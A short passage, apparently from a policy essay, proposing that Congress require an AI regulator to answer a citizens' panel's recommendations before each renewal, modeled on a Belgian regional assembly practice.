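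Citizens and experts will have little influence if officials can ignore their advice. In the Belgian region, parliament has to discuss an assembly's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. Congress could require an AI regulator to do the same before each renewal and publish the panel's advice alongside its own evidence.
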